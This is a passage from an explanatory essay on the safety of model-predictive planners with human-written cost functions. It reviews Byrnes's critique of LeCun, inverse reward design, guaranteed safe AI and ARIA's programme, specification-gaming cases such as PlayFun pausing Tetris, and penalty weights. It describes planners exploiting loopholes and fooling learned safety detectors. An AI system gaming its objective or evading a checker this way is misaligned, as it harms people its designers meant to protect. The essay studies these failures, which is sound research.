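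Byrnes claims that LeCun's proposal, as written, would almost certainly produce AI that wants to kill people. This depends on how a far more capable system would behave, and he has no experiment to support it. He also makes a much more modest claim, that nobody has yet described an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect safety. LeCun's few sentences on social drives do not refute this second claim.

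### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input rather than raw video, which fits LeCun's description. Byrnes agreed that this might help the detector generalise but didn't think it would solve the problem, and it wouldn't fix the critic's errors. Labelling might also get harder, because people can judge a video frame but would now have to judge a list of numbers that reflects how the AI interprets the scene. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of those facts the AI is representing. The world model also keeps learning, so its latent states could change in meaning while the frozen cost still treated them the old way.

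Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for the cost function and its human overseers to keep up. Leventov thought the model's higher levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That would keep the meaning of the cost function stable, but it would give up much of the learning from failed predictions that LeCun counts on.

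Leventov's other proposal was to change the architecture. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller", which learns how much the social and self-interested cost terms usually contribute to a plan in each context. For example, saving energy might normally dominate the plan for an arm movement, while people's happiness dominates the plan for a day. If self-interested terms contribute unusually heavily to a day's plan, the controller triggers replanning at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor. Leventov also suggests adding critics that judge whether plans follow sound ethics, science and epistemology.

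The controller would catch some selfish plans, but it depends on the same social score that Byrnes expects a planner to exploit. A plan that fooled the joy detector would look unusually altruistic, so the controller would have no basis for flagging it. Leventov accepts that the controller could fail, that people disagree about ethics, and that the extra critics may be impossible to train. A commenter, apparently Byrnes, replied that even if only one person's opinions mattered, he would have no idea what code to write.

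A more hopeful LessWrong post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, points out that an explicit planner lets people inspect a plan for catastrophic states before the machine carries it out, which would be an advantage over a trained policy. However, people would first have to decode the latent states, and the post warns that training the modules together might blur the line between the world model and the actor. The need for inspection also supports Byrnes's doubts about the cost function, because inspection is a check from outside that function.

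### Predictions about planners

If this view is right, people who close one loophole in a cost function will often find another. As a planner searches harder, its true performance should rise at first and then fall, even as its score on the written cost function keeps improving. Planners with written cost functions should show this pattern about as readily as systems with learned rewards. If engineers could keep strengthening a planner on an open-ended task without having to revise its cost function, that would count against the view.

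Guardrails are likely to work best against the harms they specify, and the planner is likely to cause other harms instead, as the delivery robot does when it pushes a trolley into people. If a guardrail relies on a learned detector, the planner is likely to find harmful states that the detector misses. Making the guardrail a hard constraint would not help, because the constraint would apply only to the detector's output.

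If this view is right, planners should develop unintended subgoals even when nobody writes them into the objective, and these subgoals should become more harmful as planners look further ahead and gain more ways to act. Good behaviour from a robot that plans only two seconds ahead would therefore be weak evidence against the view.

The theorems have little bearing on model exploitation, because they concern the optimiser's behaviour as scored in the true environment. Byrnes's argument about the critic, however, applies equally well to a world model. The more plans a search considers, the more chances it has to find one that looks good only because of an error in the model. For any given world model, the gap between predicted and actual cost should therefore grow with search effort.

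## The view that a written objective should be treated as evidence or formally verified

If people nearly always leave something out of a cost function, a planner may do better not to minimise that function literally. Two research programmes keep explicit planning but change the role of the written objective. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the objective as evidence of what its designers wanted. In guaranteed safe AI, a separate verifier has to show that the system meets a written safety specification.

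### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but poor evidence of what they want in others.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers tested it only in carpeted buildings, and their cost function doesn't mention metal grating. They could have written the same cost function whether they thought grating was dangerous or harmless, because the robot would have behaved identically in every test.

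Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as seconds taken and contacts with people. The robot estimates the true weights $w$ from the written weights $\tilde w$ and the test environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature total of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, so $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is that behaviour's score under the candidate weights $w$. $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about $w$. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Candidate weights are therefore probable if they give a high score to the behaviour the written reward produced, compared with the behaviour other rewards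 would have produced.

In the crowded room from earlier, a contact weight of 10 sends the robot through the gap and a weight of 30 sends it around the edge. The designers wrote 10. If those were their only two options, and both were equally likely to be right beforehand, then with $\beta = 1$ the robot should assign a probability of 0.73 to 10 being the true weight. With $\beta = 3$, which assumes more competent designers, the probability is 0.95. No test involved grating, so every candidate weight for grating fits the evidence equally well, and their probabilities stay the same as at the start.

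### Planning for the worst case

That uncertainty has no effect if the robot simply maximises its expected reward, because doing so is the same as planning with the average weights. Suppose the route over the grating takes 4 seconds and the carpeted route takes 6, and the robot thinks that crossing the grating might add 5 to the cost, add nothing, or subtract 5, with equal probability. The average cost of the grating route is 4, so the robot takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case would stay on the carpet, because the grating route could cost 9.

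Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of candidate weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case reward. They got more robust results by taking the worst case separately at each step, because different candidates can then penalise different kinds of terrain and no single candidate has to penalise them all. The method also needs a reference point, because shifting a feature's zero point can change the worst-case choice. If the reference is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists related methods, including a preference for actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

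They tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The designer's test map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of the maps on which they then ran the robot. They measured how often it entered a lava cell under four conditions:

- The robot could recognise lava, but nothing in the test map showed what weight lava should have.
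- Two sensors agreed about every cell in the test map, but on the new maps one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass.
- The robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers per cell. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot received the same numbers, but the designer put the reward on the output of a classifier that knew only those three types of terrain.

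A planner that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the planner that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it in the first three conditions. In the second condition, it headed for targets on which both sensors agreed. Both planners did much worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. This condition is the closest to LeCun's architecture, where some cost terms would depend on learned perception. The experiment used small grids and simulated designers, so it shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how well those assumptions describe real engineers.

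In an assistance game, the robot keeps collecting evidence about what people want while it works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine does best by learning from the person, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept feedback. A delivery robot might stop at the grating and ask. The game formalises Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. It also has many of the difficulties of learned rewards, because the machine needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

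### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, mainly argue for guaranteed safe AI. In this approach, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The system can be an uninterpretable neural network, provided the verifier can check it or its outputs.

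Unlike an ordinary cost function, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. If the delivery robot has to keep its chance of hitting anyone below one in a million per trip, reducing the chance further gains it nothing under the specification. The theorem on omitted variables concerned a robot that could always gain from more of something. But the delivery robot still has a task cost, and a planner that minimises travel time will use up whatever risk the specification allows.

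Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | A weaker version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models fully audited by experts (3) |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | Natural language interpreted by a black-box AI (2) | AI-written parts, all audited by people (5) |
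| Verifier (levels 0–10) | A standard set of tests (2) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9) |

LeCun's latent world model would fall at level 1, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Their scheme therefore requires much more than a planner with guardrail costs, even if the guardrails are hard constraints.

They also plan for errors in the model. Their design for a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of safety rules.

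Like LeCun, they appeal to the history of engineering, but they stress theory more than trial and redesign. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports using mathematical models for AI, although a planner, unlike a bridge, may find plans that exploit errors in the engineer's calculations.

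### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million. Its programme began in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other AI systems act only with verified guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended uses. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

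ARIA then dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities. ARIA moved the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects could finish. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

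The main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. In an earlier project, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners.

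Proofs about software have a good record, but they used to take a great deal of work. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) cites helicopter flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, and an operating-system kernel whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify. AI is reducing that work. On a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language.

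ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that verified control of physical systems is impossible. However, the programme will produce less evidence about planners than under the original plan. Verifying a firewall can rely on the exact definition of a programming language, whereas verifying a delivery robot would require a trustworthy model of how pedestrians move.

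### How far to trust the designers

Inverse reward design depends on its model of how designers make mistakes. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know which rewards the designers could have chosen and how it would have behaved under each one. It also needs a prior that gives some weight to the true reward, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only linear rewards, and they note that a linear reward probably could not represent the true one well if Lavaland's terrain were encoded as colour values.

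The method is also better suited to situations the designers never considered than to loopholes they missed. Suppose the test building contained a trolley, and the robot pushed it into people without anyone noticing. The formula assumes that behaviour in tests was approximately what the designers wanted, so it would assign a higher probability to rewards that favour pushing trolleys. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their error model is simple and suggest studying designers' systematic mistakes. They also expect that robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions, which would help with the trolley only if the robot had some reason to doubt that part of its reward.

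### When caution stops useful work

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. In a building full of unfamiliar things, such a robot might do very little.

Verification can have the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one. Suppose a person might walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the delivery robot must be able to stop before anyone reaches it. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A person could cover 3 metres in that time, so the robot has to keep 5 metres away from everybody. At half a metre per second, 0.875 metres is enough. The robot can be proven to meet the specification,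 but it will have to move very slowly in a busy room.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of formal verification for language-model agents. In one study of agents carrying out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Those agents are not model-predictive planners, but a planner also needs another way to finish its task when a safety check blocks its chosen action.

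### What a proof leaves out

Two critics question whether proofs about a model give much assurance about the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that formal verification has only moved the problem around, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

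Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Long plans therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to justify $\epsilon$ for untested situations. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to address this by learning models whose errors people can measure and whose structure a verifier can analyse.

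Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only a partial answer, because a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. The dangerous AI's model only has to be good enough to make one plan work, and nobody else has to be able to read it.

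The specification is at least as hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a measurable stand-in for "harm" may fail once a strong planner optimises against it. Automation doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when AI translates requirements from ordinary language into formal logic, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a verifier could prove the wrong property. Ammann accepts that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective of some kind, and that AI could help people find cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

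### Where the programmes stand between the two views

Both programmes combine LeCun's view that explicit planning is useful and that people should write down what they want with Russell's view that a planner should not simply minimise what they wrote. Inverse reward design still faces Byrnes's problem of describing human values, because the true reward has to be among the candidates. Guaranteed safe AI narrows the problem to defining acceptable effects, which is easier for a collision than for manipulation or distress.

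Inverse reward design would gain support if robots using it, with rewards written by real engineers, avoided unforeseen harms much more often than planners that take the reward literally, and still finished most of their tasks. It would lose support if most failures came from loopholes that were already present in testing. For guaranteed safe AI, the best evidence would be a machine that worked among people for years and kept its rate of harm below the certified limit, even after its surroundings changed. If such machines met their specifications but often hurt people in ways the specifications did not mention, the critics would be right even though the proofs were sound.

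## Do planners exploit costs that people wrote?

Planners do exploit their objectives, but published cases are rare and come mostly from video games and simulators. In most documented failures, the planner instead missed behaviour that would have scored better under its own cost function. Engineers need to distinguish the two because a stronger planner would fix only the second kind of failure.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest taking a run that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions with the written objective. If the bad version scores better, the objective probably has a loophole. For example, the delivery robot might push a trolley through a crowd and arrive in 4 seconds with no contacts of its own. Without the trolley, it would have to go around the edge,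 which takes 6 seconds. The trolley run scores better on the written cost, so this is exploitation. For planners, the scores have to cover the whole task and not just the horizon, because otherwise every short-sighted plan would count as a loophole.

### Few planners on the best-known list

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of such loopholes called *Specification Gaming Examples*. A copy from April 2024 has 62 entries. Most concern evolutionary algorithms or trained policies, and only five or six involve a planner.

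Three of those are about PlayFun, Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games, which tries button presses in an emulator and keeps the promising ones. When PlayFun was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely. In Bubble Bobble, it let its character die because the character then reappeared in a more useful place. In a hockey game, it triggered a bug that removed an opposing player and forced a draw. The Tetris case clearly passes the test for a loophole, since the unpaused game would have ended in a loss. However, instead of writing PlayFun's objective by hand, Murphy had a companion program derive it from recordings of a person playing, by looking for values in the game's memory that tended to rise.

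The closest match to a planner exploiting a written cost involves a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah. The robot was rewarded for forward speed, and an algorithm that planned with a learned model made it spin until the simulator's arithmetic overflowed. Another entry is a general remark that planners exploit errors in learned models. The sixth entry, which is doubtful, describes a copy of the Go program AlphaGo that combines search with a trained network. The copy learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it.

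The low count has several possible causes. Krakovna's list includes clear hacks but not solutions that are merely suboptimal, which excludes most failures of short-sighted planners. Hacks can be hard to distinguish from good solutions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places such behaviour on a spectrum with ingenuity, and somebody could call PlayFun's death in Bubble Bobble good play. The list also depends on submissions, and control engineers may not think to send examples.

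Engineers may also remove loopholes before anyone else sees them. An engineer can notice a planner's odd behaviour and change a weight within minutes, and the published paper then describes only the final version. Or planners may exploit their costs less often because most of them look a few seconds ahead, choose among a few actions and do one narrow job. That protection would weaken as planners improved. Five or six entries can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody has counted the planners people have built or the loopholes they have fixed.

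### Short horizons

Failures at the end of the horizon are much better documented. Suppose a full battery holds 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and can sell 2 kWh an hour. Over the next five hours, the price per kWh will be 20, 19, 18, 60 and 60 cents. A planner looks only two hours ahead and gives no value to energy left in the battery after that. It therefore sells 2 kWh in the first hour and the rest in the second, for a total of 78 cents. Waiting for the last two hours would have earned 240 cents.

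| Hours the planner looks ahead | Value of leftover energy (cents per kWh) | Earnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78 |
| 3 | 0 | 160 |
| 4 | 0 | 160 |
| 5 | 0 | 240 |
| 2 | 30 | 240 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 |

Lengthening the horizon helps only in steps. A four-hour horizon includes one expensive hour, during which the planner can sell only half the energy, so it sells the other half immediately at 20 cents. Assigning leftover energy a terminal value of 30 cents per kWh works better, because the planner then sells nothing below that price and sells when the price reaches 60 cents.

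Without a terminal value, the planner's plan is suboptimal under the written objective, because waiting scores better once all five hours count. Adding a terminal value can create a loophole, though. At 70 cents per kWh, the planner never sells, because a full battery at the end is worth 280 cents under its formula, more than the 240 it could have earned. Any value between 20 and 60 cents would have worked here, but to choose one, the engineer has to know something about prices beyond the horizon.

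In economic MPC, the cost function measures money or energy instead of distance from a set point, and the same failure occurs at a larger scale. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (Msaad and McAllister, 2026) simulated a building's worth of demand with two batteries, one small and efficient, the other 14 times as large but with higher losses. The planner looked one day ahead and almost never charged the large battery, because the small one was the better choice within a single day. Over 24 days, the planner's energy bill was 54.6% above the lowest possible. A crude rule that charged the large battery whenever the price was below a threshold, and discharged it otherwise, did better, at 39.6% above.

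Msaad and McAllister then combined the two by adding a terminal cost for ending each plan far from where the rule would have left the batteries, and the bill fell to 5.4% above the optimum. They also prove that the combined controller can't do much worse than the rule in the long run, with a margin that depends on how strongly the terminal cost pulls towards the rule. The rule supplied information that the one-day plan lacked about which prices count as cheap.

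Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*, tested 112 combinations of horizon and terminal cost on a simulated university campus with batteries, a heat pump and a heat store. With no terminal cost and a 20-minute horizon, the controller's costs were 23.5% higher than those of a schedule computed for the whole period. The gap shrank steadily to 0.09% as the horizon grew to three days. With a strong enough terminal cost, it was about 1% or less at every horizon. Wrong predictions can't explain these results, because the forecasts were perfect and the simulated campus matched the controller's model exactly. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022), however, calls leaving out the terminal conditions much more practicable, and notes that the loss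 vanishes as the horizon grows for systems that run best at a steady state.

The controller for the campus heat store let heat build up, and no terminal weight corrected this. Holding heat had no direct cost apart from small losses. Each plan met the terminal condition by emptying the store near the end of the horizon, but the horizon moved forward with every replan, so the controller never emptied it. The cost function was again missing a term and barely distinguished a full store from an empty one, so this was neither exploitation nor a mistake that added much cost. It does show that a planner can keep producing acceptable plans without ever carrying out the step that makes them acceptable.

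### When the correct cost is the wrong one to give a planner

A terminal cost adds a term to the designers' objective. Jain and colleagues replaced the whole objective. They asked which cost function would make a limited planner behave best, as judged by the true cost.

The cost that gets the right behaviour from a planner need not be the true cost. Suppose that staying behind a slow vehicle costs a car 1 per step, and changing lanes costs 6 once. Over a task of 15 steps, staying costs 15, so the car should change lanes. A planner that looks five steps ahead compares 5 with 6 and stays. It makes the same comparison at the next step, and keeps putting off the lane change until too few steps remain for it to reduce the total cost. If the designers set the cost of staying at 1.5 per step, the planner would compare 7.5 with 6 and change lanes, even though 1.5 overstates the true cost.

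In the driving simulator, the true cost was a weighted sum of features such as the squared difference from a target speed, a penalty that rises sharply near other cars, a penalty for leaving the road, and distances from lane centres. The planner planned 5 steps ahead in tasks that lasted 15 or 20 steps. To find a substitute cost, Jain and colleagues changed only the weights. They used an evolutionary search to test 85 sets of weights in the planner and kept the set that gave the lowest true cost over the full task.

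| Situation | Why the planner failed with the true cost | What changed in the substitute cost | Fall in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | The gain from changing lanes came after the horizon | A penalty for staying in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| Merging right, with a car in the way | The search got stuck in a local minimum | A smaller collision penalty and a larger one for being far from the right lane | 24% |
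| Slow car straddling two lanes, about to choose one | The planner did not allow for what it would learn before replanning | A smaller lane-line penalty and a larger one for low speed | 49% |

In the last situation, the planner with the true cost slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily, because the other driver might choose either. With the substitute cost, it kept its speed, waited for the other driver to commit to a lane, and took the free one. Jain and colleagues also added a crosswind that the planner's model left out, and the search still found substitute costs that improved performance in all three situations.

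A learned terminal cost was a partial alternative. In the first situation, it cut the true cost by 60% on its own and by 80% when combined with the substitute. Jain and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but this result is weak support for that claim because the substitute alone had cut the true cost by 86%.

All three failures are cases of suboptimality, because the true cost favoured the better behaviour every time. They still weaken the argument that written costs are safe because people can read them. The first substitute cost penalises driving in the middle of a lane, which a reader might reasonably take for a mistake. The second reduces the collision penalty, which looks reckless, yet it produced a better merge. To judge these functions, a reviewer has to know how the planner searches and how far ahead it plans, and then watch what it does.

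A substitute cost can also stop working when engineers improve the planner. In the arithmetic above, suppose heavy traffic raises the cost of changing lanes to 20. Staying costs 15, so the car should stay. But if the engineers have extended the horizon to 15 steps and kept the inflated charge of 1.5 per step, the planner calculates that staying costs 22.5 and changes lanes. A substitute can also fail in new surroundings. When Jain and colleagues tested their method on 24 unseen starting positions, a substitute fitted to one start was good enough in the first two situations. In the third, substitutes fitted to fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost.

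Engineers could keep two cost functions, one that states what they want and another that they give to the planner. The first would give them a readable standard for judging results. But the planner would minimise the second, which is less readable, and only tests could show whether the two agree.

### Weights and proxies in driving rewards

Judging from an audit by Knox and colleagues, engineers already adapt objectives to their algorithms by hand. The audit covered the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. The cars in those publications followed trained policies, but the flaws in their reward functions would also matter to a planner that used the same functions and looked far enough ahead.

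The audit has eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 publications, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
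| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Do trained cars find loopholes? | No blatant ones, and one milder case |
| Is an outcome that people care about missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count; collision and repair costs can overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
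| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

The first check concerns proxies. Designers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, which usually go with good driving but are not its purpose. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the mild loophole, a car in a racing game took poor lines through bends because its reward used a proxy, keeping to the centre of the track. A better optimiser would have kept even closer to the centre, since that was explicitly rewarded.

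The check on risk concerns weights. It asks how likely a trip must be to succeed before the reward function makes driving as good as staying parked. If $p$ is that probability and $G$ is the total reward for a trip, then

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Then $p$ is one third, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if the car crashes every 10 kilometres on average. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres between crashes, the designers would have to set the crash reward at about −10 million. Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would score as well as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers are estimated to. One of the nine came from the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say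 that nobody should hold it to real-world standards.

Arriving safely normally scores higher than crashing or staying parked, so a capable driver would still try to arrive. These results therefore do not mean that seven cars chose to crash. The low penalty matters when safe arrival is unlikely, such as in a snowstorm, when a person might decide not to drive.

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty is high, a learning algorithm that crashes often at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A planner doesn't have to learn by crashing, so it should be able to use the true penalty from the start. But planners can have a related problem. Jain and colleagues found that a smaller collision penalty helped their planner escape a local minimum.

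Trial-and-error tuning may explain the lack of catastrophic loopholes. Knox and colleagues expect that designers noticed any that arose and changed the reward. This supports LeCun's view that engineers can find and fix faults, at least in the conditions they test. But tuning also tends to fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of tests, much as Jain and colleagues' search did deliberately. The published reward function may therefore reflect what worked with a particular learner more than what its designers wanted.

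People still check such functions by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, and judged some of the checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Costs written by language models

Writing a good cost function takes a lot of tuning, and a language model might do some of that work. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn conversational instructions into objectives for a planner called MuJoCo MPC. GPT-4 first filled in a template to describe the requested movement in plain language, then wrote code that set the weights and targets of terms engineers had prepared, such as the difference between the robot's actual and desired height. It could not add terms of its own.

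The tests covered 17 simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a robot arm with a jointed hand. For each task, GPT-4 produced ten responses, and the planner ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements. One measure counts only the best of several generated cost functions for each task. This measure suits a user who can watch the results and choose, but it would overstate the reliability of a robot that had to act on the first cost function.

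When Yu and colleagues removed the step with the plain-language description, GPT-4 often rewarded the robot for an open drawer but left out a reward for moving its hand to the handle. The planner did not exploit this omission, since an open drawer would still have scored better than a closed one. It lacked a signal to guide the hand towards the handle, which a perfect planner would not have needed.

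The other omission appeared when Yu and colleagues moved to a real arm. The planner had found fast, elaborate manoeuvres that no current hardware could perform, so they added a term by hand to encourage steady movement. The gentler motion probably scored worse on the original cost function. If so, this was a mild case of Russell's omitted variables. It was also partly a modelling error, since the simulator allowed movements that the real arm could not make. The example suggests that planners are scarce on Krakovna's list because designers notice such problems, add a term, and report the change only briefly, in this case in two sentences.

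Fast correction is an advantage of this arrangement. A user taught the simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk by giving four instructions, watching the result of each before giving the next. But such a user approves only the movement they see, and will learn little about which movements would score well in other situations under the formula behind it.

Language models have become much better at writing code since 2023, so the 90% is a poor guide to what they could do now. They would probably leave out fewer things like the drawer handle, but it is less clear how often they would include a term for something nobody mentioned, such as wear on the robot's joints.

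Some newer work uses the language model differently. In *When control meets large language models* (2026), the model proposes several plans, a simulator predicts their results, and the planner selects the one with the lowest cost. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) describes the same arrangement, as well as systems that adjust the cost based on camera images. When the model only proposes plans, people still control the objective, but the stronger search can make exploitation more likely. A language model might well propose pushing a trolley through a crowd, which random sampling would be unlikely to produce, and the cost function would then rank that plan first.

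### What would settle the question

The energy and driving studies could hardly have found exploitation, because they judged the planner by a human-written formula. Azzam and colleagues measured the distance from the lowest written cost, as did Msaad and McAllister, and Jain and colleagues took their driving cost to be the true one. Exploiting a loophole in any of these formulas would have counted as good performance. How often this literature reports suboptimality therefore depends partly on how researchers measure success.

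A better experiment would keep the cost function fixed and strengthen the planner with longer horizons and more candidate plans, while people who had not seen the function judged the results. It would need an accurate simulator to rule out model errors as the cause of any failures. If the judges' ratings kept rising with the planner's score, the earlier failures were due to suboptimal planning. If the ratings fell while the score kept improving, the planner was exploiting the cost function. The task would also need objects to move and people to affect, because a battery that can only charge and discharge offers few loopholes.

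Engineering teams could supply the other missing evidence by keeping every draft of a cost function and recording the reason for each change. If they had to fix new loopholes each time they upgraded the planner, that would favour Russell's view over LeCun's.

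## Do safety terms hold when they conflict with the task?

A cost function without loopholes can still let a robot hit somebody, because the gain from finishing the task can outweigh the safety term. Engineers can prevent this with a high enough weight on the safety term, a hard constraint or a strict ranking of rules, but each works only under conditions that the engineers have to know in advance. If the safety term always takes priority, the robot may stop short of its goal or carry out a safety manoeuvre that hurts someone.

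### How a penalty gives way

Suppose the delivery robot is rolling down a corridor towards a customer 2 metres away. People are working on the floor ahead, so there is a safety line at 1 metre. If $x$ is the robot's position, the task cost is $(x-2)^2$ and the guardrail is $x \le 1$. With a linear penalty, the planner minimises

$$(x-2)^2 + w\,\max(0,\,x-1)$$

At the line, moving forward lowers the task cost at a rate of 2 per metre and raises the penalty at $w$ per metre. The robot therefore stops at the line only if $w$ is at least 2. If $w$ is 1, it stops at 1.5 metres. Doubling the task weight raises the threshold to 4, so a penalty weight of 3, which used to stop the robot at the line, now lets it reach 1.25 metres.

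Many engineers use a quadratic penalty, $w(x-1)^2$, because it is smooth and easier to optimise. It never quite holds the line.

| Weight on the guardrail | Robot stops at, with a linear penalty | Robot stops at, with a quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 1 m | 1.33 m |
| 9 | 1 m | 1.1 m |
| 99 | 1 m | 1.01 m |

Crossing the line by a centimetre lowers the robot's task cost by about 0.02, while the quadratic penalty adds only about 0.01, even at a weight of 99. A small enough violation always lowers the total cost. This may not matter for a temperature limit with a margin built in, but it would if the line marked the edge of a staircase.

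Mathematicians call a penalty exact if the planner obeys the limit whenever some plan can. If $J(u)$ is the task cost of plan $u$ and each limit has the form $g_i(u) \le 0$, the planner minimises

$$J(u) + w\sum_i \max(0,\,g_i(u))$$

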